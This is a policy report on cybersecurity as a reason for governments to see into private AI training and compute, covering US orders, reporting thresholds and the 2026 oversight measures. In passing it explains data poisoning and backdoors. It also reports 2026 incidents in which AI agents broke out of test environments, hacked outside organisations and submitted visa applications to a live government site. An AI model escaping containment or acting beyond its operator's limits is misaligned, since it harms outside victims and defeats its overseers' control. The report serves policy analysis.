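# Cybersecurity as a Reason for Government Visibility into Private AI Training and Computing

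## What governments want to know and the cybersecurity reason for it

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order directing the US Department of Commerce to collect information from companies developing the most powerful AI models. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required these companies to describe, among other things, the physical and digital protections they used to assure "the integrity of that training process against sophisticated threats". President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but cybersecurity is still one of the main reasons given for seeking such information. The European Union and several American states now require companies to report on how they build and guard AI models, and researchers have proposed extending reporting to the large computing installations that this work depends on.

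An official who received a full answer to the integrity question would learn who can change a model while the company is building it, and what would stop or expose them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe the protections a careful developer would have. Few employees can edit the training data, more than one person must approve each change, and nobody can rewrite the logs unnoticed. Hashes, short digital fingerprints that change whenever a file changes, confirm that the model in use is the one the company approved. An official could learn from such an answer that one engineer acting alone could replace a dataset, but not whether anyone had done so. Banerjee and Aarne also point out that checking a model in the middle of training is much harder than checking a finished one, because the model changes constantly and there is no fixed fingerprint to compare it with.

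When the Department of Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024, it wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that hostile actors could disable or manipulate advanced models, and that the government would find it hard to rely on a model without knowing how well it resists such attacks. Officials would use the answers to decide which models were secure enough for military equipment and other defence products, and whether the government had to act on the rest. In a statement quoted by Insurance Journal, the department said more broadly that the information would help ensure that AI systems "can withstand cyberattacks" and carry limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries.

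### Basic terms

An AI model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called model weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. A training run is the computation that adjusts the weights using data, often over weeks or months, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards.

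Compute is the processing power needed to train or run a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers; FLOP/s is how many a machine performs per second. The 2023 order set its reporting threshold for most models at 10²⁶ operations per training run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

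A compute cluster is a group of AI chips joined by a network fast enough for them to work on one job. The order set its threshold for clusters at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real runs take longer because no cluster sustains its theoretical maximum. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

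Computer security has three classic aims, which the U.S. Code (2020) defines for federal agencies. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who have no right to it, such as a spy trying to copy model weights. Integrity means guarding against improper changes or destruction. In AI development, this includes training integrity, the assurance that nobody has secretly altered the data, code or weights during training. Availability means that users can reach a system when they need it, which attackers can prevent by flooding a data centre with traffic.

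Integrity is the least familiar of these aims in AI. An attacker can use data poisoning, which means planting material in the training data to change how the finished model behaves. The result may be a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. Reviewers can't look for malicious lines as they would in ordinary software, because a model's behaviour comes from weights that nobody wrote by hand. Banerjee and Aarne also think commercial pressure is uneven. Customers punish outages at once, so companies look after availability, and theft of weights gets growing attention, but tampering gets too little from either industry or government.

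### The information that governments seek

Belfield sorted the 2024 requirements into four groups: notice of large training runs, descriptions of security, reports of big data centres and of large cloud jobs for foreign customers, and the results of safety tests. Belfield says the goal is for a government to be confident that no insecure, unsafe or secret training run is happening on its territory. Until shortly before then, governments learned of a new model when the company announced it or chose to tell them earlier.

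Some of the information governments want is about the model and the company that makes it. Under the 2024 proposal, a company would have told the Department of Commerce each quarter about training runs it planned for the next six months. It would then have answered questions about its security measures, who owned and held the weights, and its red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers to find flaws or dangerous abilities. One such ability is finding weaknesses in other people's software and writing code to exploit them.

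Governments have also asked where clusters are and how much computing power each contains. They have sought to identify customers through know-your-customer rules, which require cloud providers to verify who is renting their computing. The 2023 order included plans for such checks on foreigners who rent American computing through foreign resellers. The records would include payment details and the internet addresses from which customers logged in. A further step is to find out what a cluster is doing. Workload classification does this by inferring the kind of job from chip, network or power data. Belfield describes a simpler scheme, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work.

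Governments also want to know about incidents. These include thefts, intrusions and control incidents, in which an AI agent takes a significant uninstructed action that breaks the limits its operator set, whether or not outsiders are harmed. Recent proposals add questions about models that a company uses only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) groups these questions under the models' capabilities, their uses, the safeguards around them and the company's governance.

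### Three claims and their premises

"Cybersecurity" covers three separate claims in this debate, each with its own victim and its own culprit.

One reason for government visibility is that AI developers must be protected from theft and tampering. A company's security is normally its own affair, but a breach at an AI developer can harm many others. A thief can strip the safeguards from a stolen model, and a backdoor in a popular coding assistant could put flaws into software across the economy. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, warn that insiders, as well as outside hackers, are a danger because they could copy the weights or corrupt the data used to train the next model. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had yet reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a developer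 could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. However, the seriousness of the threat does not by itself justify a duty to report. Banerjee and Aarne, who also take tampering very seriously, recommend government-run mock attacks, voluntary standards, a centre for sharing threat information and more research, but not compulsory reports.

Another claim is that governments must find attackers who rent computing. Here the cloud company is an unwitting supplier, and the AI developer may not be involved. The 2023 order referred to foreign "malicious cyber actors" using American cloud services, and it called for reports on any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help in cyberattacks. Whether governments can find attackers this way depends largely on how the attackers work. Training a powerful model from scratch takes a great deal of rented hardware for a long time, but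 an attacker using an existing model may need very little and would look like any other small customer.

The remaining claim is that outsiders must be protected from attacks carried out by AI systems still under development. The danger starts inside the developer, because companies use their newest models internally before release. Delaney and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was in internal use from 24 February 2026 and announced on 7 April, with no plan for general sale because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Outsiders can see little of how a company uses such a model in the meantime. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that an internal model leaves none of the traces in user reports, research and the press that a released model does. The possible victims include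 critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would seriously harm a country's security, economy or public health. Such attacks have already happened. During 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other organisations, and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that formal European investigations could open that month.

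Each claim justifies a duty to report only if the threat is serious, the government lacks information about it, that information would make some useful action possible, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

| Premise | Protecting developers | Finding attackers who rent computing | Protecting outsiders from models under development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious threat | Thieves or saboteurs can reach weights or training data, and the harm spreads beyond the company | Attackers rent computing on a scale that matters to their attacks | Unreleased models can break into systems outside the company |
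| Missing information | Officials do not know how well each developer guards its training | Officials do not know who is behind an account or what the job is for | Only the developer knows what the model can do, what it can reach and what it has done |
| Possible action | Help the company, set a standard, or keep the model out of sensitive uses | Close the account, investigate, or warn likely targets | Warn victims or require stronger containment |
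| Benefit above cost | Better security outweighs the danger of keeping descriptions of defences in government files | Catching attackers outweighs the intrusion on lawful customers and their possible move to other providers | Earlier warning outweighs delay and the exposure of trade secrets |

The premise that governments lack information seems the easiest to accept. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that much of this stays private, sometimes for good reasons such as protecting intellectual property or security. But governments can also learn about AI development without compulsory reports. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) lists interviews with employees, the government's own tests and whistleblowers alongside the reports that the 2023 order required. The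 value of compulsory reports therefore depends on how much they add to these other sources. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem that voluntary channels may not solve, in which a regulator needs information to know where to look, but only oversight could compel companies to supply it.

It is harder to show that governments could act on what they learn. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that without visibility into development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. The paper calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks. But it also concedes that test scores translate poorly into levels of risk, which makes it hard to decide in advance when a government should step in, so an official could receive an accurate report and still not know how to respond.

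Disclosure carries a risk, because a good description of a company's defences is useful to attackers too. Delaney and colleagues want companies to describe their protections against insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, because publication could help a disloyal employee evade them. A government can also accept the threat without compelling companies to act. President Trump's order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, gives the same cybersecurity reason but relies on voluntary access to advanced models. The next sections test the four premises against laws, economic models, experiments, measurements and past incidents.

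### Event reports and standing reports

A company must file an event report when something goes wrong, and a standing report simply because it holds or does something, such as running a large cluster. Recent laws require both. According to Delaney and colleagues, California's law on advanced AI requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also requires them to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's law, as Kwon and Casper describe it, combines a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents with similar periodic summaries. The American proposal of 2024 relied almost entirely on standing reports. After notifying the government of a large training run or cluster, a company would have had to report every quarter and keep confirming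 that it had nothing to declare until seven quarters had passed without such activity.

An event report depends on somebody noticing the event. If a spy copies the weights undetected, or a backdoor lies dormant in a finished model, the company has nothing to report. A standing report arrives anyway, but it describes precautions and may be out of date by the time an official reads it. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can change their internal systems continuously, while neither the California nor the New York law defines which changes require a new disclosure between the regular ones.

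Standing reports and event reports also have different drawbacks. Standing reports give the government a file on the defences and facilities of every company covered, including those that never suffer a breach. Event reports give it less information, but they rely on a company to admit a problem when doing so is embarrassing, and what gets reported depends heavily on how an event is defined. If only harm to outsiders counts, a company would not have to report an agent that broke out of its test environment but damaged nothing.

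The distinction also limits how far evidence from other industries applies to AI. If a duty to report breaches has helped banks or power companies, that is evidence for event reports about AI. It is much weaker evidence that an AI company should declare its training plans and clusters in advance. The closer comparison for that is a chemical plant declaring what it stores.

In practice, one kind of report can lead to the other. In September 2026, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report about agents that allegedly took control of a German website in May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The next month, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after that summer's hacks.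 The Commission's AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Besides the incidents, it also asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

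## United States orders and proposed rules, 2021 to January 2025

American officials first took up this subject because of hackers who rented servers, not because of AI. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021). It dealt with infrastructure as a service, the business of renting out processing, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. Trump found that foreign hackers were using rented American servers to steal data and attack critical infrastructure, and that they would "transition to replacement infrastructure and destroy evidence of their prior activities" before investigators could get information through legal process. *Statement National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien* (2021) called this a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

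Trump directed the Department of Commerce to propose rules within 180 days that would make cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. Providers would keep each customer's name, national identification number, address, payment details, email address, telephone number, the internet addresses used to manage the account, and the time of each login. The department could also ban or restrict accounts held by a particular foreigner, or by people in a given country, if it found a pattern of abuse. The law firm Wiley warned in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* that the order could expand the government's ability to monitor and track internet users.

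The order rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents special powers over dealings with foreigners once they have declared a national emergency. President Barack Obama had declared one over cyberattacks in 2015. The order therefore covered only foreign customers, although providers have to ask every customer to find out who is foreign.

### The know-your-customer proposal

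The department missed Trump's deadline by two and a half years. It asked for preliminary comments in September 2021 and received 21. Some commenters thought the checks would fail because capable hackers would evade them. Others feared that the threat of bans would drive foreign customers to providers based abroad. Both objections concern whether anyone could usefully act on the information. A hacker with a stolen identity may still leave payment details and login addresses that help an investigator, but a careful one can falsify those too.

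The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control agency, published the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on 29 January 2024. It would have required every American provider, including companies that resell another provider's servers, to write a customer identification programme. Providers would have had to collect a name, address, payment source, email address, telephone number and internet addresses from every would-be customer, and verify the identity of the foreign ones. If the customer was a company, they would also have had to check any foreigner who controlled it or owned at least a quarter of it. The bureau dropped the national identification numbers that Trump had listed, judging them burdensome and unnecessary.

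Providers would have kept these customer records for two years after an account was closed or last used, so that investigators could request them if they suspected an attack. The government would instead have received an annual certification describing how each provider checked identities and detected malicious activity. Providers would also have reported how many customers they had, who their foreign resellers were, and how many foreign accounts they had failed to verify. This would have kept most of the sensitive personal data out of government files. Providers could have obtained an exemption from the identity checks by running an approved programme against abuse, and the bureau would have counted voluntary cooperation with investigators in their favour.

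President Biden's order of October 2023 led to a further duty, with no exemptions. A provider would have had to report to the bureau within 15 days whenever it knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by ignoring the signs. One of the bureau's examples was an American company that invests in a foreign company, partly through credits for its own computing services, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will train such a model.

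The report would have identified the customer and given the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates and the type of AI chip. It would also have described how the model's weights were protected and listed any hacking or insider incident in the previous four years that had led to unauthorised access to weights or source code. A cloud provider might know little of this unless its customer volunteered it, so the bureau's estimate of about 20 minutes per report, on average, looks low.

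The identity checks would have reached a hacker who rented a single server, whereas the training reports concerned only customers using enormous amounts of computing. The bureau estimated that the whole scheme would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range was wide because the bureau did not know how many companies resold cloud services. It counted 25 core providers, then added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers to get an upper limit of 1,837. The bureau conceded that it "lacks the data necessary to determine precisely the monetary benefits", and argued instead that attacks are costly and that much of the economy depends on cloud services. These points support the view that the threat is serious, but do not show how many attacks the checks would prevent.

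### Section 4.2 of the 2023 order

Section 4.2 of Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition.

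The first item required companies to report any current or planned activity to train, develop or produce such a model, including how they protected the integrity of the training process. Because companies had to report plans, officials could, in principle, ask about the protections before training began. But the order set no minimum standard for these protections. A company with weak protections could comply by describing them truthfully, and section 4.2 gave officials no power to make it improve them.

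Companies also had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and what physical and digital measures protected them. The owner and the possessor can differ, for instance when a developer keeps its model in another company's data centre. An official who knew only the owner might then ask about the wrong site.

Companies also had to report the results of red-team tests and describe what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did so, the order required the results of any tests on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the ability to affect real or virtual events through software, and the chance that a model could copy or spread itself. Of all the items companies had to report, this one came closest to protecting outsiders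 from models still under development. Officials could learn from the results that an unreleased model was able to break into other people's systems, but the company did not have to tell them if the model had actually done so.

The remaining item applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, whether or not they made AI models. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. The order did not require them to describe its defences, its users or the jobs it was running, although cluster owners that also developed covered models had to answer the other questions too. This information would help officials see who could train a large model, but by itself it would not help them judge whether an intruder could tamper with one.

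None of these items was an event report. The omission is odd because the know-your-customer proposal would have required the provider to list four years of security breaches in its report on a foreign customer's training run, while an American developer would have had to disclose the same history only if officials asked for it.

### The survey and the September 2024 rule

Biden gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to start collecting the information. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. By September, the department had collected initial responses from major AI developers and computing providers, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The United States therefore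 had some compulsory visibility into private AI training, although it never completed the permanent scheme.

The bureau proposed that scheme in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024. It would have covered American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, the foreign branches of those organisations, and anyone located in the United States. "Company" included universities and research centres. The duty to notify would have arisen in either of two cases:

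- a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations;
- a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second, whose machines were connected, directly or through one another, at more than 300 gigabits per second.

A company would have had to email a notice by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, each time covering everything planned for the six months after that date. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to explain unclear ones.

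Most of what companies would have to disclose depended on those questions, which the bureau did not publish. It promised to cover the subjects in Biden's order, but reserved the right to ask about anything else relevant to a model's safety and reliability or to national security. Companies could tell from the proposal when they would have to report, but not how much detail they would have to give. That uncertainty added to the concern about trade secrets that companies raised in their comments.

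The bureau expected between zero and 15 well-resourced technology companies to exceed the thresholds. It estimated their combined burden at 5,000 hours a year. Shared among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time, which is a trivial expense for a company that can pay for 10²⁶ operations. If the scheme was too burdensome, the reason must be the exposure of secrets or the effect on development rather than the paperwork.

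### What the thresholds meant in practice

A cluster needed about 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips on which many companies trained their models in 2024, to reach the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. Each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, and 10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000.

At 40 per cent utilisation, a more realistic rate than the theoretical maximum, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. At that speed, they would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

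| H100 chips | Theoretical maximum (operations per second) | Days to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation | Position relative to the cluster threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 116 | Below |
| 50,000 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 58 | Below |
| 100,000 | 10²⁰ | 29 | At the threshold |
| 200,000 | 2 × 10²⁰ | 14 | Above |

A company with 25,000 chips could thus avoid declaring its cluster, but would have had to declare a training run that used all of them for four months. The threshold for foreign customers was looser. Until the department set its own conditions, Biden's order covered a foreign customer's model only if its training exceeded 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster at the 10²⁰ level. A foreign customer could have stayed outside the rule by using half as many chips for twice as long.

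The September proposal also changed the definition of a cluster. Biden's interim definition had required a network speed of over 100 gigabits per second and machines in a single data centre. The bureau proposed tripling the speed, which would have excluded slower networks, and dropping the single-site condition, which would have stopped companies from avoiding the rule by dividing a cluster between two closely connected buildings. It also specified that companies should count a chip's speed "without sparsity". Sparsity lets a chip skip certain zeros in a calculation, which roughly doubles the advertised speed of an H100. At that higher speed, 50,000 chips would have reached the threshold.

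The bureau did not say which number format to use when calculating a cluster's speed. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers assumed above, so a company that trained its models with 8-bit numbers might have had to report a cluster of 50,000 chips.

Biden's order set a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A thousand H100s could perform that many operations in about three days at 40 per cent utilisation. The bureau left these models for a separate survey, so they are not reflected in the small number of companies it expected the September rule to cover.

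The calculation also shows that a company could start and finish a large run before having to report it. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s decided in late April to begin a month-long run on 1 June. Its next notice would not have been due until 15 July, about two weeks after the run ended, and its answers to the bureau's questions would have come later still. Companies usually plan their largest runs further ahead, but as chips become faster and clusters larger, a run could more easily begin and end before the next quarterly notice.

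In September 2024, the bureau wrote that the operations threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", so the scheme was aimed at the next generation of models. Biden's order required the department to update the thresholds regularly. This was important because the number of operations measures the scale of training rather than the danger of the resulting model, and better methods can produce a capable model with less computing.

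### The defence reason and the cybersecurity reason

Biden's order and the September proposal gave cybersecurity different degrees of importance. In the order, Biden relied on the national emergency over cyberattacks for reports on foreign customers, and gave the threat from foreign hackers as the reason. For reports by American developers and cluster owners, he relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law intended to keep American industry able to supply the national defence. The stated aim of those reports was "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for defence and the protection of critical infrastructure.

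By September 2024, defence had become the most prominent reason given for the reporting requirements. In its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the bureau said the proposed rule would help the department assess "defense-relevant capabilities", and it listed cybersecurity measures among the things companies would report. In the Federal Register, the bureau began with the needs of the arms industry. It said that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI to make their equipment more accurate and manoeuvrable, makers of satellites and radar used it to clean up signals, and cybersecurity companies used it to respond to attacks faster. These industries would need the most powerful models to stay competitive, so the government had to know how many companies were building them and whether it should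 encourage more.

Cybersecurity mattered to this argument mainly because a model had to be secure to be reliable in military use. The bureau also wanted to prepare for hostile states and groups that might steal or misuse American models. These are real security concerns, but they are narrower than the danger that a breach at one developer could harm the public. The argument about reliability would not cover, for example, a backdoor in a model that no defence company uses.

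The two reasons also support different questions. Officials concerned with defence supply need to know how many models and clusters exist, even if all of them are perfectly secure, while those concerned with tampering need to know who can alter the training data and how the company would notice, but don't need a forecast of industrial capacity. Only the defence reason fully explains the request for clusters' sizes and locations. The questions about training integrity and the protection of weights fit both reasons, and cybersecurity justifies them better than it justifies the rest of the scheme.

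### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The bureau's legal power depended on a defence purpose, which gave it a practical reason to put defence first. The Act allows a president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to inspect records and premises, and to take sworn testimony. It expressly covers information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Presidents have delegated the power to the Department of Commerce, which regularly uses it to survey industries about their production, employment, supply chains and finances.

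The basic objection is that the Act concerns supply, while section 4.2 looks like safety regulation. No shortage of AI models threatened the armed forces in 2023, and asking whether a model could spread itself is very different from asking how many radar sets a factory can build. The bureau answered that supply includes quality. An unreliable model could cause fatal accidents in military equipment, and a vulnerable one could fail under attack, so test results and security measures help determine whether industry can deliver what the armed forces need. The bureau added that the defence industry must be ready to counter dangerous abilities that enemies might use.

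This answer is reasonable for a model that the military may buy, but it has no obvious limit. Arms manufacturers use office software, cloud storage and electricity, and each could fail or come under attack. By the same reasoning, a president could demand regular security reports from almost any important supplier. The Act's definition of national defence does little to prevent this, since it covers homeland security and "any directly related activity" as well as military production. The bureau could point to the small number of companies affected, but it chose that limit itself and could have lowered the thresholds or lengthened the list of questions later.

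An industrial survey normally describes a sector at one point in time, but the September rule would have required companies to report every quarter for as long as they built large models. The bureau answered that officials need an "ongoing assessment" to have current information about a fast-moving industry. The Act's wording favours the government here, because it lets the president require whatever reports are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". But the reports must relate to the enforcement or administration of the Act, so the government would still have had to show that each question served the defence industry.

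The Act's power to obtain information was thus a firmer basis for asking about the security of models with a likely military use than for supervising AI development in general. Congress could have removed the doubt by passing a law that required AI developers to report specified risks. It had not done so when Biden left office, so the scheme still depended on an order that the next president could revoke.

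### Revocation and what became of the proposals

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. In a further order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, he told his advisers on science, AI and national security to immediately review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under the revoked order. The review covered the survey and the proposed rules.

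The September 2024 proposal was still not final in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, and the department issued no final rule before Biden left office in January 2025. The revocation then removed the order that had instructed the department to write the rule. It did not affect the Defense Production Act, so the government kept its underlying power to survey the industry.

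The know-your-customer proposal was in a different position because it rested on two orders. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on foreign training runs and for the identity checks by foreign resellers. It did not affect Executive Order 13984, Trump's 2021 order, which required American providers to check their foreign customers. Biden had also continued the underlying emergency, telling Congress in January 2025 that serious foreign cyberattacks still posed "an unusual and extraordinary threat" (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 119-13*). In June 2025, Trump amended Biden's last cybersecurity order instead of revoking it, and cited the same emergency powers (Federal Register, 2025).

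The identity checks therefore kept their legal basis and had the support of both presidents' orders, but the department had not finalised them by January 2025. Since then, it appears not to have finalised or formally withdrawn either proposal.

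## What governments can require or request in 2026

Since the two American proposals stalled, the federal government has learned about private AI development mainly by asking companies to cooperate. The European Union and California can compel companies to provide some of the same information and can fine those that refuse. Some of these measures apply only when a company is about to release a model, while others also cover training or the model's use inside the company.

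### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House had postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the order would make American companies less competitive. The final version cut the government's time to review a model from a proposed 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

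Trump gave several agencies until 1 August to develop secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies included the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

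The Biden administration based its reporting requirement on the number of operations used to train a model. Trump's order is based on what the model can do, so a dangerous model still qualifies if a company finds a way to train it with fewer operations. But nobody knows whether a model qualifies until someone tests it. The tests are secret, so a developer may not be able to determine this alone, and the process starts only if the developer approaches the government.

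A participating developer can ask officials to assess a model that is still in development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose some of these partners together. The order also provides for secrecy and intellectual property protection during the review.

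The 30 days end when a model is first released to outsiders, so they may not cover all of its earlier internal use. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. If the framework had existed then, and Anthropic had first shared the model with partners on the day of the announcement, a full 30-day review would have started after staff had already used the model for 12 days.

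Access to a model lets officials measure its hacking abilities instead of relying on the developer's results. It doesn't show them who could have altered the training data or how well the company guards the weights. Officials may still ask about these things. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that companies taking part could face more probing questions about training data, model design and red-team tests. But the order does not require answers, and it has no equivalent of the 2023 requirements to report training runs and large clusters.

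Another part of the order told the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by 2 July, working with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. According to the text in the Federal Register, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, checks that reported flaws are real, and helps distribute repairs in order of urgency. It gives officials information about weaknesses in everyone's software but very little about AI developers. Still, governments must be able to act on what they learn, and the clearinghouse helps with that. An official who discovers that a new model can break into a common operating system needs a way to get that system repaired before attackers have a similar model. It was unclear in July how the clearinghouse would pay for this work. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested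 money for it for the 2027 financial year.

The order also says that nothing in its section on advanced models authorises compulsory licences, permits or advance clearance for developing or releasing a model. It does not mention compulsory reporting or change the Defense Production Act, so the Department of Commerce could probably still send AI companies a compulsory survey like the one of January 2024, although that would fit poorly with the order's criticism of "overly burdensome regulation".

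### How voluntary the order is in practice

A company that ignores the order faces no penalty. But in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden think it may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or being chosen as a trusted partner. TechTarget also doubts whether the review will remain voluntary for companies that sell to federal agencies or hope to. These predictions were made in June and July, before the framework was due, and neither source cites a company that lost a contract for staying out.

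The administration has also used stronger measures. According to the Congressional Research Service, it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A developer that knows this could happen has a reason to cooperate, whether or not the order includes penalties.

This pressure works best on companies that want federal business or fear federal intervention, and less well on a developer that sells little to the government and doesn't expect officials to notice its model. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had earlier signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major models before and after release.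 The agreements did not include every leading developer and had no provision for informing the public about the tests.

Companies with poor security have a particular reason to decline voluntary access, because a close look would embarrass them. Officials may therefore learn most about the developers they least need to worry about. A related presidential memorandum of 5 June may lessen this problem, since it directed defence and intelligence agencies to help companies secure their data centres and AI technology. The Congressional Research Service says the help could include joint testing and technical support, which gives companies something in return for admitting a weakness.

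### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, the White House announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies on "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that six leading developers joined the government in the accord.

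After meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump then announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted visa applications to a live government website, the Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Its leaders added that they would not tolerate "delayed notification."

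No new law made this a legal duty. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, and that Trump had called the September accord "morally binding". A developer that did not report would risk angering the administration and perhaps losing government contracts, but it would not be fined for breaking a reporting rule. "Immediately" is also a hard standard to apply. Engineers may need days to establish whether an agent left its test environment, and it is unclear whether they should report a suspicion or wait until they are sure.

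The Force may eventually make its demand more definite. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter at the October meeting, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, ending on about 12 February 2027. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models.

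Daws reported that Clayton may let the leading companies set up an organisation to regulate themselves on safety and security. Such an organisation could write detailed standards faster than Congress, and its members would understand the technology, but they would also decide how much to reveal about themselves. If it could expel members or publish their failures, it might be more useful to officials than a moral promise. However, a government that relied on it would see private training only through the industry's representatives.

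The choice of officials matters too. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, pointed out that the project left out CISA, the agency that normally works with private companies on cybersecurity. A warning that an AI agent is attacking hospitals does little good unless it reaches the hospitals, and CISA already has relationships with the operators of such systems.

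### The October practices on control incidents

On 16 October, the day after the Force's meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) called it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on the closed environments in which companies test their models.

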